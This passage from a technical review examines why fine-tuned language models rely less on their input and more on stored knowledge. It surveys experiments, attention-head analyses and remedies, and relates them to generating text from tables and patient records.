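The tests used three sets of questions. One has 400 questions about invented events, such as an earthquake in 2030 after which Afghanistan moves its capital from Kabul to Herat. On these, Llama 2's reliance on the passage rose from 40% to almost 90% during fine-tuning and then declined. Another set has 500 biographies with swapped names, such as one in which Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa. In the last set, which has no passages, the model must end a famous saying with the wrong word, for example "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Accuracy there rose from 40% to 70% and then fell, so the effect is not limited to questions about a passage.

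The average score on four standard benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, science and reading comprehension, kept rising long after reliance on the input had started to fall, so it did not reveal the decline. The reading benchmark, SQuAD, asks about supplied passages, but those passages agree with the facts, so stored knowledge can help a model answer. Explicit instructions to answer only from the passage did not prevent the decline.

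Comparisons of finished models also suggest that fine-tuning reduces reliance on the input. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), pretrained models had a context reliance of 0.65 to 0.87 when the prompt contained a short false statement, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for their instruction-tuned versions.

### Ruling out simpler causes

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline in reliance on the input, mostly with Llama 2 and Alpaca. Overfitting is unlikely, because reliance often peaked well before the model had seen the whole training set once. General forgetting is also unlikely, because the benchmark scores did not fall. Their main experiments trained only small added matrices, but training all the weights gave the same pattern.

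Memorising facts that contradict the test passages during fine-tuning does not fully explain why the model came to rely less on its input. About 5% of the Alpaca examples mention a country or its capital. When the researchers removed these examples and tested the model on passages with false capitals, its reliance on the passages still rose and then fell. The model had therefore become more likely to answer from memory even about facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

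A shortage of examples with passages does not fully explain the fall. Only about 30% of Alpaca examples have any input besides the instruction, but training on those alone did not prevent the fall. Neither did training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

The fall almost disappeared when they removed the examples that the model could complete without the passage. They measured this with perplexity, computed with the passage hidden:

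PPL(y) = exp( − (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here *q* is the question or instruction and *n* is the length of the response *y*. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty, and 20 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers deleted the quarter of the examples with the lowest perplexity. Training on the rest of Alpaca barely reduced the model's reliance on its input, and training on SQuAD filtered the same way did not reduce it at all.

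The remaining examples are mostly context-critical, meaning the model cannot predict the target text without reading the input. For example, if a passage says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, a model must use the passage to name Emmy's instrument, whereas it could name Einstein's from memory.

An input can also become unnecessary partway through a response. Suppose a passage names a country and the instruction asks for its five top goalscorers. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding ones, so once it has seen the first player's name, it can infer the country and continue from memory. A long response gives the model many chances to do this.

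### How the gradient reverses

Examples that the model predicts badly contribute most to the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. At the start, context-critical examples have a high loss, and the model can lower it by attending more to the input. As their loss falls, these examples contribute less to the gradient. Much of the remaining gradient then comes from examples in which stored knowledge predicts the answer better than the input does, and training moves attention back towards the words that trigger this knowledge.

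Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". These are the supplied answer *c*, the subject *s* and the relation *r*. The model scores all possible answers by adding up what each token contributes:

z = a_c v(c) + a_s v(s) + a_r v(r)

The attention weights a_c, a_s and a_r sum to 1, and v(·) is a list of scores, one for each possible answer. The list v(c) favours the supplied answer, while v(s) holds whatever the model has stored about the subject. The main proof keeps these lists fixed and trains only the attention. Initially a_r is zero and the other two weights are equal. Apart from a constant, each example then pushes attention towards the input by this amount:

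push = a_c a_s × (1 − p) × [ v_y(c) − v_y(s) ]

Here *y* is the correct answer, *p* is its probability, and v_y(c) and v_y(s) are the scores that the supplied answer and the subject contribute to it. The bracketed term is positive for a context-critical example, because the model has stored nothing useful about the subject. It is negative when stored knowledge supports the answer more strongly than the input does. The factor (1 − p) shrinks as the correct answer becomes more probable, and the product a_c a_s approaches zero when nearly all attention is on one token.

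Suppose an invented training set has one example of each kind. In both examples, the supplied token adds 6 to the correct answer's score. The subject adds 12 if the model already knows the fact and nothing if it does not. Another 50 answers each have a score of zero. The table shows the effect of one large training step.

| Example | Attention on input | Probability of correct answer | Push towards input |
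|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact, before the step | 0.50 | 0.29 | +1.07 |
| Known fact, before the step | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Unknown fact, after the step | 0.99 | 0.88 | +0.01 |
| Known fact, after the step | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.03 |

Before the training step, the unknown fact almost entirely determines the direction of the update. After it, the known fact has the larger effect, so the next step reduces attention to the input. This happens even though the input gives the correct answer in both examples and nothing in the training data rewards ignoring it.

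The proof covers only two training steps, assumes at least as many context-critical examples as others, and makes the first step large enough to produce the reversal. It shows that the reversal can happen in a very simple network, which is weaker evidence than the filtering experiments. In Llama 2, average attention to the passage rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

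Adding training examples that have no input and that the model can answer from memory increases the push towards the subject. If training can also change the lists v, the model starts to store the answer together with the subject, so it may later need the input less for an example that required it at first. Repeated passes over a small dataset could weaken the model's reliance on its input in this way, although the filtered Alpaca data showed little sign of it.

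### Training with and without passages

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, compared two versions of each of three models. They trained one version on instructions and responses alone, and the other on the same kind of data with relevant passages inserted before the sentences they support. The training set had 29,000 examples. Both versions then answered questions from 11 datasets with a passage available. In one of these datasets, the passages contradict common knowledge.

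| Model | Conflicting questions, trained without passages | Conflicting questions, trained with passages | All 11 datasets, trained without passages | All 11 datasets, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% | 52.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 66.5% |

Training with passages helped most on the conflicting questions, although it lowered the scores on a few of the other datasets. It also changed what the models attended to. Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the text received the most attention as Llama 3.1 generated each token. The passage received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens after training with passages, compared with 23.6% after training without them. The model trained without passages attended most often to its own earlier output. Lee and colleagues also compared the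 model's internal vectors with and without a passage in the prompt. The average similarity was 0.83 after training without passages and 0.55 after training with them, so adding a passage changed the internal processing much more in the model trained with passages.

When the models had to answer with no passage, the version trained with passages did worse than the version trained without them, although its average on seven general language tests was slightly higher (68.4 against 68.2). A test with false training answers suggests that a model is less likely to store an answer in its weights when the training input supplies it. Models trained on the false answers alone memorised more of them, and lost more of their earlier knowledge, than models that also received passages stating those answers.

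These findings seem to contradict context-parametric inversion. Lee and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the earlier work used training data without passages. That explains only part of the difference, because reliance also fell when Goyal and colleagues trained on SQuAD and on the part of Alpaca that has inputs. A more likely explanation is that Lee and colleagues compared finished models, whereas Goyal and colleagues followed one model through training. A model trained with passages could lose some of its peak reliance and still rely on its input much more than one trained without them.

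The order of training also matters. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B first on summarisation and on questions with supplied passages, then on general instructions without supplied passages. After the second stage, the model's faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the model was prompted not to include new information. The score comes from software that checks whether the source supports each sentence. Longer outputs explain part of the fall, but faithfulness also dropped sharply among outputs no longer than the reference answer. A standard measure of overlap with the reference texts fell only from 0.34 to 0.32.

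Reversing the order, by training the instruction-tuned model Vicuna-7B on the tasks with passages, made the model more faithful but lowered its score for following general instructions by 37.9%. That loss may be acceptable for a system that only describes records.

### Losses linked to the chat template

Chat models use a template, a set of special markers that separate the user's text from the model's response. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that these markers can make a model worse at retrieving what the user supplied. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked a question about that sentence. Most of the instruction-tuned models they tested missed more of the sentence's key words than their pretrained versions did. Removing the template from the prompt sharply reduced the error rate, sometimes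 to below its level before instruction tuning.

Fine-tuning had therefore not destroyed the models' ability to find the sentence. With the template, the models gave less attention to the user's text and more to the part marked as the response. To test whether this shift affected retrieval, Wang and colleagues reduced the attention weights on everything except the user's text, then rescaled all the weights to sum to 1 again. In the chat version of Llama 2 13B, this raised the share of key words found from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. The adjustment also slightly reduced scores on DROP, a test that requires calculations with numbers from a passage.

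This test measures retrieval, and the passage does not conflict with the model's stored knowledge. The test is more relevant to omissions than to additions, because a model that overlooks part of a long record cannot report that part.

### Tests on models tuned for one field

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) report the most direct test on models fine-tuned for a single subject. They trained five sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions from health, law, economics or psychology. One version of the training data had only the questions. In the others, eight sentences came before each question. None, four or all of these sentences supported the correct answer, and the rest came from another field. The table shows accuracy on new health questions for the largest model, which has 14 billion weights.

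| Fine-tuning data | No sentences at test | Supporting sentences at test | Misleading sentences at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.0% | 95.0% | 36.9% |
| Questions only | 68.8% | 92.2% | 46.1% |
| Eight sentences from another field | 68.1% | 92.2% | 43.3% |
| Four relevant, four from another field | 68.8% | 95.7% | 27.7% |
| Eight relevant sentences | 66.7% | 95.7% | 24.8% |

A low score in the right-hand column means that the misleading sentences often changed the answer. A model that describes records should follow its input, so a low score is desirable here, although it would be a failure in an exam. Fine-tuning on questions alone weakened the models' reliance on their input, and fine-tuning with relevant sentences strengthened it. Fine-tuning with irrelevant sentences had much the same effect as fine-tuning on questions alone. On average over the four fields, the gap between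 scores with supporting sentences and scores with misleading ones was 18 to 43 percentage points wider after training with eight relevant sentences than after training with eight irrelevant ones, depending on the model's size.

The result also limits the conclusions from context-parametric inversion. The 14-billion model already answered 73% of the health questions without help, so it did not need the sentences in many of its training examples, yet its reliance on them still increased. The formula for the push may explain why. An example moves attention away from the input only if stored knowledge predicts the answer better than the input does. Here the sentences were short and pointed clearly to the answer, which raised accuracy to 95%, so they were a better predictor than the model's stored knowledge.

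An experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues supports this reading. They trained very small models from scratch on four artificial tasks, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. More examples made the models depend on the prompt in two tasks, operations on binary numbers and on letter strings, but made little difference in digit arithmetic and a simple cipher. The gradients also became smaller on average in the first two tasks only, which the researchers take as a sign that the examples offered an easier solution.

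### What this implies for data-to-text training

We can only infer how these results carry over to data-to-text generation. Every training example has an input, which favours reliance on it, and the input usually states the required facts directly. But every SQuAD question also comes with a passage, and reliance still fell. The effect should depend on how much of each reference text a model can predict without the input, and on whether those predictions are more accurate than what it gets from reading the input.

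A WebNLG input might give Buzz Aldrin's birthplace as Glen Ridge, New Jersey. The model has to read the input to write his name. But once the reference text has supplied "Buzz Aldrin was born in", a model that has stored the birthplace can continue from memory. The same sentence can therefore contain some words that train the model to read the input and others that don't. In a radiology report, the size of a particular nodule depends on the patient, but "heart size is normal" is often a safe guess. The model can learn how common that phrase is during fine-tuning, without any medical knowledge from pretraining.

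The main test beds should differ accordingly:

| Training data | Content that needs the input | Content a model may predict without it | Expected effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | Facts about obscure people and places | Well-known DBpedia facts | Depends on how well known the subjects are |
| ToTTo | Values from little-known tables | Facts that Wikipedia also states in prose | Weaker for famous subjects |
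| RotoWire | Points and rebounds in one game | Players' teams, stock phrases | Stronger for numbers |
| MIMIC | One patient's measurements and unusual doses | Normal findings, standard doses | Stronger for individual values, weaker for routine content |

The last row is the most worrying in practice. A model could learn to copy potassium values reliably and still write "heart size is normal" for a patient with an enlarged heart, because that phrase was nearly always right in training. Reference texts with unsupported content worsen this problem, since reading the input more closely never helps the model predict that content.

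The effect may be smaller when turning records into text than in question answering. According to *Task Matters* (2025), conflicts between input and memory have little effect on tasks that need little stored knowledge. Copying values from a table is close to such a task. Santillana's fine-tuned Formula 1 models had high precision, which fits this expectation because their training texts consisted almost entirely of details from particular races. However, the uniformity of those texts could also explain the high precision.

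Nobody seems to have tracked context reliance step by step while fine-tuning a model on tables or patient records. The health experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues comes closest, but it used multiple-choice questions and tested only finished models. The usual check, monitoring the loss on held-out examples, would not reveal a decline in context reliance. In those examples, as in the training data, the common dose is usually the correct one, so a model that guesses it more often can still appear to improve. To detect the decline, a developer would have to test saved versions of the model on records with altered values.

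### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to filter out training examples whose output the model can predict without the input. When Goyal and colleagues did this, the model's reliance on its input nearly stopped falling, but its benchmark scores dropped. They also note that such examples are hard to identify in many instruction datasets because these do not store the input separately from the request. Data-to-text datasets do, so they do not have this problem.

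Another takes its place, however. A reference text full of unsupported statements is also hard to predict without the input, so a filter based only on perplexity would keep it. A better filter would compare the two probabilities:

gain(x, y) = (1/n) Σ [ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The gain is high when the input helps with prediction and close to zero for both routine phrases and statements that the input does not support. Filippova's divergence score uses a similar comparison, but to identify tokens that the input makes harder to predict. Filtering by gain is untested as a way to preserve data-to-text models' reliance on the input. It could also remove too many examples of patients with normal findings, which a medical model must still learn to describe.

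**Counterfactual data augmentation** adds training examples in which the input contradicts common knowledge and the target follows the input, so answering from memory produces a high loss. Goyal and colleagues added questions about passages with swapped names to Alpaca, equal to 10% of the dataset. The model then relied on its input much more for the biographies, which also have swapped names, but not for the altered sayings. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, probably because the new examples discouraged answers that agree with known facts. In TULU, the added examples were only 1% of the data and made little difference to either result.

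*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless uses the same approach to make models follow retrieved documents. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports a less favourable result for questions that require a model to combine a false premise with true stored facts. Simple fine-tuning on such questions taught the model shortcuts or damaged its knowledge. Describing a table rarely requires this combination, so the method may suit data-to-text generation better. A program can create training examples that closely resemble the task by swapping a value in both the table and its description. It is less certain that training on swapped birthplaces would also make a model rely more on its input for drug doses, because the benefit carried over poorly to the altered sayings.

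In medicine, stronger reliance on the input can also be dangerous. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, replaced treatments in clinical trial reports with invented words, toxic substances and other implausible alternatives. Leading models overwhelmingly gave confident answers based on the altered evidence. This suggests that weak reliance on the input is not a general property of current models, at least when the input is detailed evidence rather than a single false statement. A system that describes records needs a separate check for dangerous values, because even a perfectly faithful model would repeat a typing error in the record.

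**Query-key fine-tuning** updates only the matrices that determine where attention goes. It leaves unchanged the feed-forward layers and the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on. The idea follows from the one-layer analysis, in which changes to the value matrix let the model memorise answers. Goyal and colleagues found that the method increased reliance on the input for the invented events but not for the biographies or the sayings, and that it could lower benchmark scores.

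Uzunoglu and colleagues found a clearer effect when they compared updating all the attention weights with updating only the feed-forward layers. They trained three smaller Qwen3 models with relevant sentences. When the sentences at test time were misleading, the attention-only versions scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower than the feed-forward-only versions, which means the sentences influenced them more. When the sentences were supporting, they scored 2 to 9 points higher. The choice of which weights to update therefore affects how much a model relies on its input, but only when the input is useful in the training data.

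The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose keeps all the training examples and marks those that depend on the user's text. They first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and use its attention to score each response:

s(y) = (1/n) Σₜ max_h Σ_u A_h(yₜ, u)

A_h(yₜ, u) is the attention that head *h* gives to token *u* of the user's text when processing response token yₜ. The score takes the attention from the head that attends most to the user's text and averages it over the response. With a threshold of 0.6, only 10% of the requests in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. The researchers added a special token to these requests, trained the model again and included the token in every test prompt.

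Accuracy on SQuAD rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and training set. The largest gain was on the hidden-sentence test, where Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT improved from 0.34 to 0.70. The same model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Wang and colleagues warn that the token can also encode other features of the marked examples, such as their style, especially when there are few of them. In data-to-text training, one mark per example may be too coarse, because a report can mix a patient's values with routine phrases.

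Some systems must both describe records and answer general questions, so their training has to balance the two. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of training examples with passages, an even mix gave the best balance in a single model. Two separate models, one for requests with a passage and one for requests without, did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6. Wu and colleagues instead started from a model trained on mixed data, generated several responses to each prompt, and trained it further on those that scored best for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness improved by up to 18.8% over simple mixing. A hospital system that only turns records into text does not need this compromise and can be trained entirely on examples with inputs.

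## How input and stored knowledge compete inside the network

Fine-tuning affects how strongly a model relies on its input overall, but a calculation that the network repeats for every token determines whether each word follows the input or stored knowledge. In the heart-failure record, the severity is moderate, so the model should write "moderate" after "A 71-year-old with". If "severe heart failure" was more common in the pretraining text, however, some parts of the network will raise the probability of "moderate" while others raise the probability of "severe".

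### From the record to the final scores

Each layer of a transformer adds something to every token's vector. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write this as

x_i(l) = x_i(l − 1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here x_i(l) is the vector for token *i* after layer *l*, a_i(l) is what the attention heads add, and m_i(l) is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the vector, a word's score is roughly the sum of contributions from individual heads and feed-forward layers. The table gives invented contributions for the two candidate words.

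| Source of the contribution | "moderate" | "severe" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy from the record | 2.0 | 0 |
| Heads that retrieve stored knowledge | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Total score | 3.5 | 3.7 |

If these are the only candidates, the probability of "moderate" is e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^3.7), or 0.45. Without the copying heads it would be 0.10, so the record has a large effect, but greedy decoding still produces "severe". A model can therefore distort its input without ignoring it. In a real network the contributions are harder to separate, because what a later layer adds depends on what earlier layers have added.

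Jin and colleagues traced how information reaches the answer in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for that country's capital. They used only countries whose capital the model knew. When they switched off a few neighbouring layers at a time, they found that the early feed-forward layers mattered most for the words of the prompt, probably because these layers add related information to the vector of a word such as "France". In the middle and later layers, attention from the final position, where the model chooses its answer, mattered most.

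They then blocked attention from the final position to one part of the prompt at a time. The final position received the content of the question first, then the false answer from "Rome" and the stored answer mainly from "France". When the model was about to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking attention to "France" made it less probable. Attention to the input therefore does not prove that a model is using what the input states. In the patient record, attention to "heart failure" could bring in the typical severity, while attention to "moderate" brings in the recorded severity.

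Newer models show similar timing. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) converted the vector after each layer into word probabilities for models from four families. The probabilities of the answer stated in the input and the answer stored in the model separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

### Context heads, memory heads and heads that do both

Jin and colleagues call attention heads "context heads" if they raise the score of the answer in the input, and "memory heads" if they raise the score of the stored answer. A head may be active whenever the model gives a certain answer without causing that answer, so researchers change the head's output and measure the effect on the model's answer. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces the head's output with zeros or with its average value. But ablating one head also changes what later heads receive,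 so some or all of the measured effect may come from them.

Path patching isolates the direct contribution of a head in three runs:

1. The model processes the original prompt, and the researchers record the output of every head.
2. The model processes a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder stands in for "Rome", and they record the outputs again.
3. The model processes the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from run 1, except the head under test, which receives its output from run 2.

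The importance of head *h* for following the input is the average of this difference over many prompts:

S(h) = [p(Rome) − p(Paris)] in run 1 − [p(Rome) − p(Paris)] in run 3

A large positive value means that the answer "Rome" depended on what this head carried. Jin and colleagues used such scores to select heads for removal in eight models with up to 13 billion weights. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers that followed the input from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing context heads raised the share that followed stored knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%. The heads they found using questions about capitals also affected answers about languages, countries and continents. Jin and colleagues warn, however, that these heads may have other functions that removal would damage.

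The two labels are less clear-cut than these results suggest. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave the model Gemma false information about capital cities, either in a single sentence or in a longer, persuasive passage. Two of the four context heads that were most influential with single sentences had the opposite effect with passages. One of these two changed the probability of the false answer by 0.13 in one direction with the sentence and by 0.17 in the other with the passage. A head's effect evidently depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers.

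They also showed how ordinary training can produce a head with both functions. Their simplified transformer learns two tasks. One is to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and the other is to recall the stored answer for a subject. The weights of one head can hold both skills. When a prompt triggers both at once, the model's answer depends on which of these products is larger:

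exp(C₁) × C₃ for the copied word, exp(C₂) × C₄ for the stored answer

C₁ and C₂ determine how much the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly it then promotes each answer. The conflict arises because the same prompt happens to trigger two useful skills, and neither has to be faulty.

Copying is also not very selective. Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* and found that a sentence becomes more probable as output when it appears in the prompt, even if it is false or does not answer the question. In the models they examined more closely, 2% to 4% of the attention heads controlled this effect, and it was weaker in larger models. This suggests that when the input is a long record, copying could make any value in it more probable, including one from the wrong row.

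### The same heads before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning could lower context reliance by making different heads responsible for the choice, or by changing how strongly the same heads act. *Rewired or Gated?*, from September 2026, compares these explanations in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts contradict well-known facts about athletes' sports, official languages, company headquarters and capitals. A terse prompt gives one false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", then repeats its beginning for the model to complete. An elaborated prompt surrounds the false claim with invented evidence, such as Messi joining the NBA. The table shows context reliance by model and prompt type.

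| Model | Terse, before tuning | Terse, after tuning | Elaborated, before tuning | Elaborated, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

After tuning, the models rejected most terse false statements but still accepted nearly all elaborated ones. Besides giving better evidence, the elaborated prompts repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question, which could also make the models rely more on the context. The researchers tested the models without a chat template, although tuned models normally run with one.

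The researchers ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's output would move the model between the two answers. They then measured the overlap between the lists for the two versions of a model by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. For example, two top-ten lists that share nine heads have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. The researchers had decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would mean that the same heads still mattered, and one below 0.3 that tuning had rewired the network. One analysis gave 0.74 for Llama, 0.82 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, exactly on the 0.6 boundary. A direct comparison of top-ten lists gave Qwen 0.82 for terse prompts and 1.00 for elaborated ones.

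The connections between components changed more. For the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. The overlap depends on how many connections are counted. In Qwen, it was 0.67 for the top ten and 0.35 for the top thousand. The important heads stayed in the upper half of the network in all three models.

The causal evidence comes from an ablation experiment, in which the researchers replaced the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their averages and measured context reliance on the terse prompts again. As a control, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same half of the network.

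| Model | Change before tuning | Change after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.83 | −0.34 |

The random sets changed context reliance by only −0.03 to +0.02 on average. The effects after tuning are smaller partly because the tuned models already followed few of the false statements. Ablating five memory heads raised context reliance by just 0.04 to 0.25, so many more components probably support the stored answer. Path patching on 20 heads per model gave a similar ranking in all six models, but no single correlation was statistically significant.

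This is good evidence that a few context heads matter both before and after tuning. It doesn't fully explain why the models became less reliant on the prompt. The researchers scored each head's role as

(c − m) / (|c| + |m|)

where *c* and *m* are the head's effects on the false answer in the prompt and on the stored answer. A pure context head scores +1 and a pure memory head −1. Tuning changed the average score by only −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. In Qwen, this is a tiny shift towards context, although context reliance fell by 0.43. The size of each head's contribution may have changed without altering this ratio, or the feed-forward layers may have changed.

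Instruction tuning does not lower context reliance in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues compared pretrained and further-trained versions within two newer families, using short false statements. The further-trained versions of Qwen3 gave the stored answer less often, by 12.7 percentage points on average. In Ministral 3, the instruction-tuned versions gave the stored answer 20.9 points more often, while the versions trained for reasoning gave it 5.0 points less often. Changing only the wording of the question could shift the share of stored answers by up to 95 points. The only consistent effect was that elaborating the false statement into a coherent passage made the false answer more probable in all 31 models, though by very little in some.

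A table cell such as "Severity: moderate" resembles the terse statement more than the elaborated one, because it gives a value once, without explanation or supporting detail. If the comparison holds, some instruction-tuned models would be more likely to replace an unexpected value from a table than the same value from a detailed clinical note. This is an inference, since neither study used tables or asked for a description. Both asked the model about a single fact and supplied a false answer. A record usually contains true values that fit together, and the model has no stored answer for that patient, only an expectation of what is typical. Fine-tuning on records would also change how much the model relies on its input rather than its stored knowledge.

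### Feed-forward layers and errors in longer texts

In the head experiments, models gave answers of one or a few words. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined whole responses from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents or data supplied with the request. They used RAGTruth, a collection of question-answering, news-summary and data-to-text responses in which people labelled unsupported content. Their main analysis was of Llama 2 7B Chat.

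They computed two scores for each output token. The external context score of a head measures how closely the output resembles the part of the input that the head attends to:

E = cos(e, x)

Here *x* is the token's vector in the last layer, and *e* is the average last-layer vector of the 10% of input tokens that receive the most attention from the head. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction:

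P = JSD(q_before, q_after)

The two distributions q are the word probabilities the vector would give just before and just after the layer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when they are identical and grows the more they differ.

In responses with unsupported content, the context score was lower for 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, and the knowledge score was higher in the later feed-forward layers. The heads most closely linked to errors tended to be those that copy tokens. Further analysis suggested that these heads usually attended to the right part of the input, but the model lost the information afterwards. A model could therefore describe a record incorrectly even when it had attended to the correct cell.

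These scores do not prove that stored knowledge caused the errors. An unsupported phrase is likely to differ from the input in meaning, which lowers the context score whatever the reason for the error. A feed-forward layer can also change a prediction for reasons other than adding a stored fact, such as grammar. Sun and colleagues therefore added noise to the attention of the copying heads or amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both interventions made correct responses less probable, and did so more than interventions on other heads and layers. This shows that correct responses depend on these components, but it is weaker evidence that the same components caused the model's own errors.

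The finding also appears to conflict with a result from GPT-2 XL, where switching off late feed-forward layers had little effect. The experiments differ too much to settle whether the two results conflict. GPT-2 XL was completing a known fact, whereas Llama 2 was writing full responses. A layer that is unnecessary for recalling a capital city may still affect word choice in a long text.

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, repeated the analysis with a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, on questions about financial reports. They again found the link between late feed-forward layers and errors, but not the special role of copying heads. They then trained a classifier on the two scores to detect responses with unsupported content. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 74.7% on the small model's own responses and 75.4% on responses written by GPT-4.1 mini. In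 the second test, the scores still came from the small model reading GPT-4.1 mini's text, so they don't measure what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini and must partly measure how well the text matches the document. The scores are therefore useful for detecting unsupported content but less convincing as an explanation of why models produce it.

### Linearised graphs and tables

The short facts in a linearised record may be harder for a model to use than prose. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, suggest that a bare triple such as "Einstein, played_instrument, violin" provides little context for building a stable internal representation. The model would then rely on stored knowledge instead. This explanation is consistent with the difference between terse and elaborated statements, but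 they did not test the same facts in both forms.

The group extended this work in May 2026. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, gave Llama 2 7B Chat 5,000 questions about films, each with up to 20 linearised triples that contained the answer. They build on *ReDeEP* but use different scores. Structural shortcut reliance (SSR) compares the attention on a small set of core facts with the attention on everything else:

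SSR = average over layers, heads and answer tokens of [A(S) − A(rest)]

S contains the triples on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer, and A is the share of attention that a set of tokens receives. SSR is 1 if all attention goes to the core facts and −1 if none does. The semantic alignment score (SAS) compares each answer token with the supplied facts:

SAS = (1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

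Here *T* is the number of answer tokens, hₜ is the vector for token *t* near the end of the network, and gᵢ is the vector for fact *i*, which is one of the core facts or their neighbours. The maximum selects the fact most similar to the token.

Li and colleagues divided the answers into four groups by splitting each score at its median. They later did the same with questions that require two linked facts and with questions about Wikipedia tables. The table shows the share of answers they counted as hallucinations, which here means answers that overlap too little with the correct one.

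| SSR | SAS | One fact | Two linked facts | Wikipedia tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

In all three tests, answers with broad attention and high alignment had the lowest error rate. The worst group always had low alignment, but it had low SSR in two tests and high SSR in the other. High SSR is also hard to interpret as a fault, because when a question needs only one fact, the core facts contain the answer and the model should attend to them. On the tables, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time in every group, which suggests that it often could not do the task.

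Each score alone is a weak predictor of whether an answer is correct. On the one-fact questions, the correlation with the correctness label was −0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS, so they account for about 0.3% and 2% of the variation. With 5,000 examples, even effects this small are statistically significant. Given one wrong and one correct answer, a classifier that combined both scores ranked the wrong one as riskier about 83% of the time, compared with 55% for SSR alone and 63% for SAS alone. However, the correct answer defines the core facts, so computing the scores this way requires knowing that answer first.

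The differences were in the same direction in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Shuffling the facts outside the core set barely changed which answers had high SSR, so the order of those facts does not explain the result. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational. They did not change the alignment inside the model to see whether errors followed, so low alignment could be either a cause or a consequence of choosing a wrong answer. The scores also don't show whether the model lost a fact while reading the input, which can be tested more directly with probes of omitted entities.

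### Context-aware decoding

If stored knowledge adds too much to a word's score, one remedy is to estimate that contribution and subtract it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for each token, with and without the input. It then scores each candidate *y* as follows:

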